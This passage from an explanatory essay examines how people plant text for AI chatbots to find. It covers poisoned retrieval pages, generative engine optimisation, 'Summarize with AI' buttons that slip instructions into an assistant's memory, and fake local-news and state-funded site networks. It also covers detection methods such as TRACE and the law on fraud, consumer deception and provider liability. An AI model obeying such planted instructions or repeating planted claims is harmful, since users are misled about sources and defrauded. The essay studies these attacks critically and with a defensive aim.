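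Evidence about a network has similar limits. The Pravda sites share a design and often the same text, and their working accounts on X all follow each other, so someone almost certainly coordinates them. The link to TigerWeb helps explain the coordination, but it doesn't show whether the people who run the software think a particular story is false, or whether they had chatbots in mind when they copied it. The person who invented Jepp Hansen must have known the story was false, but someone who only maintains the program that translated it might never have read it.

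### Tracing an answer to its source

All of this assumes the investigator has found the page. Even a provider with a log of the retrieved pages may not know which words in them led to the answer. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure this directly with a method called TRACE.

Inside a model, every token is a list of numbers. TRACE estimates how much a tiny change to a token's numbers would change the probability that the model produces a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". In symbols,

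influence of token i = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | x)‖

where x is the text the model has received, y is the fixed phrase, and ∇ᵢ measures how steeply the log of the probability changes with the numbers for token i. The software finds the most influential tokens in each retrieved document, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase stands out in several documents, it becomes a suspect. The software then repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:" and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across documents.

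The researchers tested TRACE on six small models, using five planted passages per question of the kind used in *PoisonedRAG*. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE caught more than 90 percent of the attacks on nearly all the models. On two of the three question collections, it also picked out words from the manipulator's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time, without being given that answer. An earlier method, RAGForensics, starts with a specific answer that someone suspects and works back to the documents behind it. That suits an investigator who already has a complaint, while TRACE can check a question before the user sees any answer.

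However, TRACE detects agreement between documents, and genuine documents also agree. In tests on 17 sets of genuine passages, each with at least three that supported the correct answer, it raised a false alarm 39 percent of the time. The phrase it flagged as suspicious was usually the correct answer. Chen and colleagues say the method can't determine whether a consensus is benign or malicious. The comparison of three chatbots has the same limitation.

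False alarms are also a problem because most questions have nothing to do with planted text. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught about 88 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged about 13 percent of clean questions. At those rates, if manipulators targeted 10 of 10,000 questions, TRACE would catch about 9 and raise more than 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers therefore recommend it only as a first filter, before a closer check.

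Outsiders can't run this calculation on a commercial chatbot because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. The calculation also needs several documents that promote the same answer, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted page like Germain's hot-dog ranking.

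## When does promotion aimed at AI systems become deception?

The fraudsters behind the false phone numbers needed someone to believe a falsehood. Marketing is harder to judge, because a company can try to get chatbots to recommend it without saying anything false or hiding who it is. Companies, political campaigners and governments now write web pages partly for AI systems to read. Whether they deceive the people who get the AI systems' answers depends on what false belief, if any, they want those people to have.

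### What the founding study measured

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or changing web pages so that AI systems cite them more prominently. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023) to help site owners, who lose visitors when people read an AI answer instead of clicking on links.

A search engine lists pages in order, so a page's rank shows how visible it is. An AI answer mixes several pages together. The researchers therefore counted the words in the sentences that cite a page and gave more weight to early sentences:

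visibility = Σ w·e^(−p/n) ÷ total words in the answer

Here w is the number of words in a sentence that cites the page, p is that sentence's position in the answer and n is the number of sentences in the answer. The scores are then rescaled so that those of all the cited pages add up to 100 percent. If an answer has five equally long sentences, each citing a different page, the first page scores about 29 percent and the last about 13 percent.

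Their collection held 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them reserved for testing, each with the text of Google's top five results. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. A language model rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and the researchers measured how the page's visibility changed. Unchanged pages had an average visibility of 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2 percent, an improvement of about 41 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old trick for search engines, lowered it slightly.

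*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most GEO studies keep the set of documents fixed. They measure how much of an answer comes from a page once the system has retrieved it, which gives little indication of whether the system will find that page.

The visibility scores also don't depend on whether the added material is true. In one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the rewritten page claims "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" without a source, and its visibility rose by 65.5 percent. That statistic is new information, although the researchers say their examples add no substantial new information. A site owner who published such a figure without checking it would resemble Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about.

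Generative engine optimization (GEO) doesn't have to involve deception. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that its cooperative rewriting method outperformed adversarial ones without making the answers less useful. In *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, a short instruction to the AI system to flag questionable content put obvious manipulation at a disadvantage, and the rewriting software moved towards ordinary prose, though obvious manipulation is the easiest kind to flag. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), legitimate rewriting and attacks such as planted instructions differ in intent but both work by changing the text. The technique alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is deceiving people.

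### A company that ranks itself first

Suppose a software firm publishes "The ten best invoicing programs" on its blog and ranks its own product first. A freelancer asks a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot recommends that product.

If the firm sincerely thinks its product is the best, it doesn't deceive the freelancer about the product's quality, even if it is wrong. But a ranking of ten programs suggests that somebody compared them. If nobody at the firm has opened the other nine, the firm has invited a false belief about how the ranking was made, even if its product really is the best. In the hot-dog ranking, Germain also reported a comparison that never took place.

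Visitors to the blog can see who wrote the list, as on Germain's website, but the freelancer may see only the chatbot's recommendation. The firm signed its article and the chatbot left the signature out, so it isn't obvious that the firm has deceived anyone about the source.

One way to judge this is to ask whether the firm's plan would still work if the answer began "According to the company that makes it". If the firm only wants a place on the freelancer's shortlist, the plan might still work. If the firm publishes such lists because chatbots turn them into what looks like independent advice, it needs the freelancer to be wrong about the source. Two firms could publish identical pages for these different reasons. In a middle case, a firm expects chatbots to drop its name but doesn't depend on this. Like the researchers who invented an eye disease, it foresees a false belief but doesn't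 need it. That can be careless without being deception on the traditional definition.

### Buttons that plant a memory

The intention is easier to infer in a practice that Microsoft (2026) reported in February. Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the reader's own AI assistant with a prompt already written. The prompt requests a summary of the page but also instructs the assistant to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the page.

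Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add to a website.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

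A reader who clicks the button already has a false belief before the assistant answers, because they think the button only asks for a summary. The company wrote both the label and the hidden request, and it presumably hid the request because few people would click a button that openly told the assistant to trust the company from then on. The reader has therefore been deceived about what the button does, even if the company fully deserves trust. Microsoft calls this "deceptive packaging". The button can still deceive most people even though a careful reader could discover the request by holding the mouse over it and reading the whole link.

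The saved note records trust in the company as the user's own preference, though the user never expressed it. If the assistant later recommends the company, a second false belief may follow, because the user may think the assistant has weighed the alternatives when it is partly following the company's instruction.

Unlike a bookmark button, this button is not labelled with what it does, though a company might compare it to a bookmark or a newsletter sign-up because those also help a business stay in someone's mind. If the button were openly labelled as saving the company to the assistant's memory, the label would remove the first false belief, and anyone who chose to click it would be less likely to form the second.

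### Local newspapers with one candidate

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described 37 linked websites that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. Ten of them look like local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon claims to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about the candidate Sean McCann.

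NPR, the US public radio broadcaster, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 37 questions about the ten races. ChatGPT cited the network's sites in 19 answers, and in 17 of those it cited a supposed local news site. When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. NPR also asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan, and ChatGPT cited a site from the network every time. Such candidates get little news coverage, so these questions probably fall into data voids. NPR asked each question only once, so the rates are rough, and it didn't measure what voters believed.

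An article can mislead people about who published it even if every sentence is accurate. McCann may have the most detailed plan, and the network's articles link to sources for their claims, including voting records and mainstream news reports. But the name "Kalamazoo Beacon" suggests a newsroom in Kalamazoo, when in fact someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September and registered all but one of them within eight minutes.

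The sites also mislead people about their independence. A voter who trusts a local paper's verdict on McCann's plan assumes the paper would have said if his opponent's were better. The Beacon has never published a story about anyone else, so its praise is no evidence that he compares well.

The number of sites may also create a false impression of agreement, as the forty invented patients did for the herbal tea. Each of the ten candidates has a supposed news site and a second site with opinion articles. The candidates also appear on 17 other sites that cover a state or a theme, yet all the signs suggest that a single operator runs every site.

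NPR couldn't identify the operator. JoAnna Mendoza, one of the promoted candidates, and the House Democrats' campaign arm both denied running the sites. Still, the sites' design is good evidence of intent. In early October, all ten supposed news sites had the same description, which promised local news "in neutral third-person news style" and community stories once there was a way to source them. The operator had decided to make the sites look like neutral newspapers before having any other news to publish.

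Unlike the software firm's blog, the site misleads even readers who visit it. A user who follows the usual advice and checks the chatbot's source will see what looks like a local newspaper's name and may trust the answer more. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that pretending to be a news outlet is deceptive. On Fallis's account, such a site can be disinformation even if every article on it is accurate.

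### Isn't all advertising selective?

Someone who promotes a candidate this way could reply that every advertiser wants people to believe some things and overlook others. A carmaker advertises fuel economy and leaves out the cost of repairs. If choosing favourable truths were deception, every job application and election leaflet would be deceptive, and calling something deceptive would no longer mark it as objectionable. On this view, people who write for chatbots are doing what advertisers have always done, and their opponents are free to do the same.

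Presenting only the favourable facts isn't deception as long as the audience knows who is speaking. A defence lawyer may leave out everything that counts against the client, because the jury knows whose side the lawyer is on. If the client's cousin got onto the jury under a false name and made the same speech, the other jurors would be misled even if every word was true, because they would take it for the opinion of someone with nothing to gain.

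Even if chatbot users should know by now that the web is full of marketing, they can't tell which of a chatbot's sentences to discount. If they distrusted everything equally, they would also ignore the independent sources that ChatGPT cited beside the partisan sites. Disguise would still help advertisers even if users were wary, because people discount a newspaper less than a leaflet.

The reply is much better as a defence of the software firm, which signed its advertisement. If users mistake the chatbot's version of the advertisement for a neutral opinion, the chatbot's design may be more to blame than the firm.

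### Governments that sign their pages

Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, also signs its pages, but it writes them for Israel. According to the trade publication O'Dwyer's (2025), it signed a four-month, $6 million contract on 27 August 2025 with the advertising group Havas, which was acting for Israel. The stated purpose was a campaign against antisemitism in the United States. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, found that the contract also called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". In other words, Israel was paying to influence how chatbots such as ChatGPT present certain subjects.

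These details are public because US law requires agents of foreign governments to register and file their contracts. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) names Havas Media Network as its foreign principal and says the two have a formal written contract. The US Department of Justice lists Clock Tower X's client as the State of Israel, via Havas's German branch. Poulson found a December 2025 filing that raised the contract total to $9 million (*Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*). The news site Drop Site gives $46.5 million, which may reflect later agreements.

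The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counted at least 11 websites, with names such as Econora, Paxpoint and Fact Signal. Each presents itself as a separate project on a topic such as trade, peace or fact-checking, but all of them state that Clock Tower X runs them on behalf of the State of Israel. Parscale told the newspaper that he was being transparent and correcting false claims by Iran.

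His defence is stronger than any the operator of the Kalamazoo Beacon could offer, because anyone who reads to the bottom of a page on these sites learns who paid for it and can see that the sites share an owner. Much of the content is also opinion. One article from the site Allyvia, which Clock Tower X filed in February 2026, argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would suit Trump's foreign policy. People can disagree with that, but it isn't a false statement of fact, and a government may argue its case in public.

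Drop Site reports that most of these sites get a few hundred visitors a month and concludes that their main audience is chatbots. If so, the people Israel hopes to persuade will rarely see the sites' disclosure. When Drop Site asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as the top source. A user who reads only that word may believe that it sums up independent opinion.

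It is hard to establish whether Clock Tower X intends people to believe that the sites are independent. The contract calls for a certain framing, but the parts quoted in these reports don't call for concealing the client, and the framing might persuade even people who know who is behind it. Still, the company would have little reason to use eleven brands with separate identities if it wanted everyone to know that one government was speaking. The separate brands are therefore some evidence that it wants the sites to seem independent, while the disclosures are evidence against this. If deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, it is reasonable to doubt that this is deception. The disclosures make very little difference if only the effect on users matters, because they appear at the foot of pages that users don't read.

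Evidence of that effect is mixed. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites, but Drop Site found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot cited them. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" even without Allyvia.

Search engines spread state propaganda too. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, and that the two cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. The failure rates are hard to compare, because a chatbot failed if it repeated a falsehood or accepted a false premise, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. But a search result at least takes the reader to the page itself, where a footer like Clock Tower X's could still help.

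### Where Google draws the line

On 15 May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policy. Google now defines spam as techniques used to "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and gives attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Search as an example. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

The word "or" means someone can break Google's rules without deceiving any user. White text on a white background is spam even if it is true, because its only purpose is to influence the search system. Google can enforce such a rule without finding out what anybody believed, which philosophical definitions of deception often require.

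But the policy still raises questions of purpose. Google's *Latest documentation updates* show that, alongside the change, the company published advice on how to optimise pages for its AI features. Google therefore allows optimising but forbids manipulating, and the difference often lies in why someone made a page. One rule forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings instead of helping users, for example by creating several sites "with the intent of hiding the scaled nature of the content". That description seems to fit the network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon. It fits Clock Tower X less well, because its sites name their common owner. A firm that ranks itself first on one blog doesn't clearly match any listed practice, although the general definition might cover it. Microsoft's memory buttons mostly fall outside the policy, which applies only to Google Search.

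A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the new wording was "a clarification, not any change in approach", according to *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Germain's follow-up to his hot-dog experiment. PPC Land (2026), which covers online marketing, also found that the update added no new rules and only applied existing ones to AI answers. Germain replied that Google had described its efforts against AI spam in 2025, almost a year before his experiment. If the approach is the same, it had already failed to stop his invented championship.

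In NPR's October test, neither Gemini nor Google's AI Overviews cited any of the 37 partisan sites, and none of the sites appeared on the first page of Google's results. This is some evidence that Google had become better at excluding such material by then. But NPR didn't run the same questions before May, and a search engine may rank month-old websites low for ordinary reasons. Gemini also refused to answer seven of the questions, so its good result comes partly from caution about elections. ChatGPT, which Google's policy doesn't cover, cited the network in about half of its answers.

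## What does the law call it, and who is responsible?

Google can drop a manipulator's page from its results, but only the law can punish the manipulator or make them compensate a victim. The main legal difficulty is that deceiving someone means making them believe something false, and a machine presumably believes nothing. Lawyers faced this problem decades before chatbots, when people began cheating machines.

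### Deception with nobody deceived

Deception in English criminal law used to require a human victim. In *DPP v Ray* (1974), Lord Morris held that deception needs "some person or persons who will have been deceived", as quoted in *The Fraud Act 2006* (2007), an article about the later reform. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), the judges reasoned that nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind.

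This left a gap in the law on services obtained from machines. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, explained in its 2002 report *Fraud* that someone who cheated a machine out of goods had usually committed theft. But someone who used another person's card details to pay a website for internet access had obtained a service, which isn't property, and had committed no offence.

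Card frauds on human cashiers were also hard to describe as deception. The bank pays the shop even if the customer has no right to use the card, so cashiers rarely think about whether the customer does. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that such a customer deceives the cashier if the cashier would have refused the card on learning the truth. The Law Commission pointed out that many lawyers found this artificial, since it treats people as deceived about something they never considered. A chatbot user who dials a number without wondering whose it is would be in a similar position to the cashier.

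The UK Parliament dealt with both problems by making the lie itself the crime. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. The representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it is, or might be. Under subsection 5, a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of someone entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. Collins (2026) points out in *The industrialisation of fraud* that nobody has to believe the falsehood.

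If English law applies to them, the Dark Sourcery fraudsters, who plant false airline phone numbers, would therefore commit this offence when they post a number. Prosecutors wouldn't have to find a passenger who believed the number or show which page the chatbot had used. The words "or might be" also cover someone like Michael, who vouched for a bridge he knew nothing about, if he did so dishonestly and for gain.

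The Fraud Act 2006 counts only gains and losses of money or other property. A propagandist who invents a dead Danish pilot to change opinions about a war probably falls outside it, although he deceives people on almost any definition. The Act also fits planted instructions poorly. "Recommend this shop" is a command, so a prosecutor would have to find an implied statement of fact in it or use computer misuse law instead. The UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) concluded that the Act can cope with rapidly developing technology. That seems right for planted claims made for money, but more doubtful for hidden commands.

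The parliament of the Australian state of New South Wales kept the word "deception" but extended its definition to computers in the *Crimes (Computers and Forgery) Amendment 1989*. In 2009, it put a similar definition into section 192B of the state's Crimes Act. Deception under that section includes conduct by a person that causes a computer to make a response that the person "is not authorised to cause it to make" (quoted in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 192B Crimes Act 1900*). The person must act intentionally or recklessly, but neither the computer nor anyone else has to believe anything.

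This definition suits planted instructions well. A company that makes a stranger's assistant save a note praising the company would struggle to claim that anyone authorised this. Planted claims are less clear, because search engine operators invite everyone to publish pages and then choose which ones to use. *Moore v R* (2016) is a reason not to read the definition too broadly. According to Stacks Law Firm, a bank customer hadn't deceived his bank, so the prosecution relied on the computer part of section 192B. He served five months of a four-and-a-half-year prison sentence before the state's Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him.

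### How Denmark lost a £1.4 billion claim

The difference between deceiving a system and taking advantage of it decided one of the largest fraud claims ever tried in London. Danish companies used to send 27 percent of each dividend to the national tax authority, SKAT. Some foreign shareholders, such as tax-exempt American pension funds, could claim this tax back. Between 2012 and 2015, traders including Sanjay Shah, the founder of Solo Capital, used share deals around dividend dates to generate 4,170 refund claims. SKAT paid all of them, a total of about 12.1 billion kroner, although none was valid under Danish tax law.

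SKAT sued for deceit, which requires more than the Fraud Act does. It had to show that false statements in the claims had induced it to pay. In the Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker found that they hadn't, and that most of the alleged statements had never been made.

SKAT's claims went through a clerk, Sven Nielsen, although people often describe its system as automated. By 2015 he was handling 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the figures were consistent and that the right papers were attached, but he was not concerned with whether the claimant had owned any shares. In some of the claims, the only alleged false statement may have been in the agents' covering letters, which he ignored.

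The judge accepted that a system can rely on a statement even if nobody thinks about the statement, which he called systemic reliance. Suppose an online form for claiming a payment has a box next to the words "I owned these shares". Software rejects any form without a tick, and no official reads the forms. If the designers required the tick because they wanted applicants to state that they owned the shares, they relied in advance on everyone who would later make that statement. That reliance is complete each time the software accepts a form, and an applicant who ticked the box falsely has induced the payment. The same reasoning applies if a clerk checks for ticks without considering what they mean.

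So systemic reliance depends on why people designed the system as they did. SKAT called no witness who could explain this first-hand, and its own documents counted against it. In 2006 a French company claimed back more than half the tax on one dividend. Senior officials discussed the case and recognised that the usual paperwork didn't show whether a claimant was entitled to a refund. SKAT later simplified the form and stopped asking the Danish company that paid the dividend to certify that it had deducted the tax. In 2012 an official wrote that he dared not put a figure on the losses from unjustified claims. The judge concluded that SKAT paid claims knowing that nobody was making the statements it later complained of.

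Shah had given much the same explanation on German television in 2021, arguing that if there is a big sign on the street saying "please help yourself", people will help themselves. The judge found him dishonest in various ways but thought this remark candid.

A business can still have a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation if its automated system was inadequate, as long as the system's decisions depended on the lie. The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) explains that a defendant can't escape by arguing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. Denmark lost because the alleged lies played no part in its decisions. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) therefore goes too far when it warns that an inadequate automated system "will be fatal" to a claim.

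The ruling may not stand. *Denmark Has Until Dec. 12 To Appeal £1.4B Cum-Ex Defeat* (Dourou, 2025) reports that the judge refused permission to appeal, but according to Dechert, SKAT obtained it in January 2026 and the appeal is due to be heard in March 2027. Other courts have viewed the scheme differently. A Danish court convicted Shah, and a New York jury awarded SKAT 500 million dollars against several other participants or companies involved, though they applied different laws to different evidence.

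Systemic reliance matters when no human reads the answer. A passenger who calls a planted number doesn't need it, because she believed the number herself. But suppose an AI shopping agent pays a cloned shop on its own. If its developers wrote a rule that it may pay only sites that identify themselves as the named retailer, the clone's false name induced the payment, much like the ticked box. If the agent chose the shop through billions of numbers adjusted in training, its owner may have no such rule to point to and may struggle to prove what the payment depended on.

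### Acting through someone who doesn't know

Whether or not a chatbot can be deceived, the fraudsters could argue that the chatbot gave the passenger the number. Criminal law has long answered such arguments with the doctrine of innocent agency, under which someone who gets an unknowing person to carry out a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves.

In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother wanted her baby dead and gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, saying it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though she hadn't planned for the boy to give the poison.

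The fraudsters remain responsible whether the chatbot is in the nurse's position or is only a machine they used as a tool. The same is true of the man who left the false number with the hotel receptionist. The question of agency does not matter under US federal law, which punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

The comparison is imperfect because the mother chose her nurse, whereas fraudsters leave text where any system might pick it up, without knowing whether any will. This makes it harder to prove that a particular post led to a particular loss. An English fraud prosecution can avoid this problem because the offence is complete once someone makes the false representation. New South Wales's general fraud offence requires a result, such as a financial loss, so the prosecution would have to show that the planted page led to the AI's answer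 and that the answer led to the payment.

Civil courts can also hold a liar responsible when an honest go-between passes on the lie. In *Commercial Banking Co of Sydney v R H Brown & Co* (1972), wool growers wanted to know whether a buyer could pay. They asked their own bank, which asked the buyer's bank. The buyer's bank gave a reassuring reply that it knew was false, and the growers' bank passed it on in good faith. The High Court of Australia held the buyer's bank liable to the growers for deceit, though it had never dealt with them, because it had intended its answer to reach a customer of the other bank. By the same reasoning, a passenger could sue whoever planted the phone number, if she could find them and show that they intended it to reach people like her.

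### Laws that ask only about the effect

Consumer law often treats an honest mistake the same as a lie. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in commerce, and its 1983 policy statement sets out a three-part test. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the misleading point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

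This test doesn't depend on the seller's state of mind. If the sincere believer in herbal tea for migraine sells the tea, the FTC could stop him from making the claim, wherever he publishes it. The test also doesn't require that anyone was misled, only that the practice is likely to mislead.

Two FTC rules from 2024 come close to covering planted text. One forbids falsely posing as a business, as the people behind the false support numbers do. The other forbids a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. A software firm that ranks itself first on its own signed blog probably complies with this rule, even if a chatbot later repeats the ranking without naming the firm as its source. The firm would probably break the rule if it set up a supposedly independent comparison site for chatbots to find.

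The European counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to make a purchasing decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Like Fallis's account of disinformation, the directive also covers accurate information if its presentation misleads.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show that an honest trader can still engage in a misleading practice. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels could be booked only through it. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, then broke the promise without telling the agency. The court ruled that the advertisement could be misleading even though the agency had been careful. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the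 period a bill covered, so he paid for a few extra days. The court held that a single mistake affecting a single customer can be a misleading practice. Park and colleagues, by contrast, count only systematic falsehoods as deception.

These laws cover less than their wording suggests. They apply to trade, so they mostly don't cover a fake local newspaper that promotes a candidate for Congress. They are also better at stopping a practice than at deciding who is to blame for it, which is an advantage for a regulator that wants false health claims removed.

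### Whom does the EU AI Act bind?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act appears to address this problem directly. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

However, the ban applies to putting such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The Act mainly addresses providers, who develop systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them under their own authority for professional purposes. Someone who plants a web page is neither. He has no authority over ChatGPT, and only a very broad reading of "use" would count him as using it when a stranger asks it a question. He could fall under the ban if he ran his own chatbot to trick people, but he could do that without planting a page.

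The ban is also hard to apply to the provider. A chatbot that repeats a planted number gives the user a false belief, but nobody at the provider has designed a deceptive technique into it. The word "purposefully" suggests that accidental falsehoods aren't enough to violate the ban.

Article 15 deals with manipulators more directly, but only as a danger for others to guard against. Once it applies, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to make them resistant to outsiders who try to change their outputs, including by poisoning training data or using inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. An ordinary chatbot answering a question about an airline is usually not one of them, so the clearest rule against poisoning doesn't cover the most common case.

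Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills this gap. It requires very large search engines such as Google Search to assess serious risks from their services, including how deliberate manipulation by outsiders contributes to them. That gives regulators a way to question Google about planted text in AI Overviews. The Act doesn't punish the person who planted the text, which is left to national laws on fraud and consumer protection.

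### When does the provider become responsible?

Every provider of a chatbot that searches the web knows that some pages contain planted text. That knowledge alone is unlikely to make a provider negligent, since the same is true of anyone who runs a search engine or a library. The case for negligence is stronger once somebody has told the provider that a particular phone number belongs to fraudsters.

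In the United States, courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A failure to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people a month see a fraudulent number and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $400. The expected loss is 500 × 0.01 × $400 = $2,000 a month. If blocking the number costs $100 of staff time, leaving it in place looks careless. Having a model check every retrieved page is harder to justify, because most of the extra computing would be spent on harmless pages.

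By this standard, OpenAI is open to criticism for closing the Dark Sourcery researchers' report. Even without reproducing any of the false answers, it could have blocked the phone numbers on which the researchers had reached impostors. In its defence, a provider has to check complaints before acting on them, because a dishonest company could otherwise get its competitor's real number blocked.

A careless provider doesn't necessarily owe anyone compensation. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI provider would want the same treatment, but a chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a publisher prints other people's books. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof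 of fault, but it compensates only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a passenger who lost only money would get nothing under it.

American providers may have a second defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts haven't settled whether this covers AI answers. If it does, it should protect a provider better when the chatbot copies a planted number than when it makes one up, because someone else provided the planted number. A person defrauded through a planted number could then have a weaker claim against the provider than a person harmed by a number the chatbot made up.

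Companies that use a chatbot to speak about their own business are in a weaker legal position. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have known which part of the site to trust. However, ChatGPT's provider can't know every airline's phone number the way an airline knows its own fares.

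The law can also treat silence as deceptive, though much less often than Chisholm and Feehan do. Under section 3 of the Fraud Act, dishonestly withholding information, for gain or to cause loss, is fraud only if the defendant has a legal duty to disclose it. Providers have no general duty to warn users about every suspicious page. The FTC's test is easier to meet because it includes omissions that leave consumers with a materially false impression. If a provider advertised that it verified phone numbers while knowing that it didn't, it would be deceiving users about its own product, even if it had never heard of the fraudsters.

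### What a disclaimer achieves

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Nobody had planted the claim. The journalist found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it.

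The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. Given the warnings and what the journalist already knew, a reasonable reader in his place wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent. His argument that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes would have made the company liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

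A passenger who lost money to a planted number would have a stronger case on most of these points. She believed the answer and acted on it, and if somebody had already reported the number, OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors would be a weaker defence. The warning would still count against her, but less than it did against Walters, because a notice that the chatbot can be wrong applies to every answer and gives her no reason to doubt this number in particular. As of October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a provider is liable for repeating a planted falsehood.

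A disclaimer can protect someone who was careless, but not someone who lied. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an English advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable report on one of the agency's clients. The bank had stated that it gave the report "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that this disclaimer defeated the negligence claim. The buyer's bank in the Australian wool case had used a similar disclaimer but still had to pay, because it knew its report was false.
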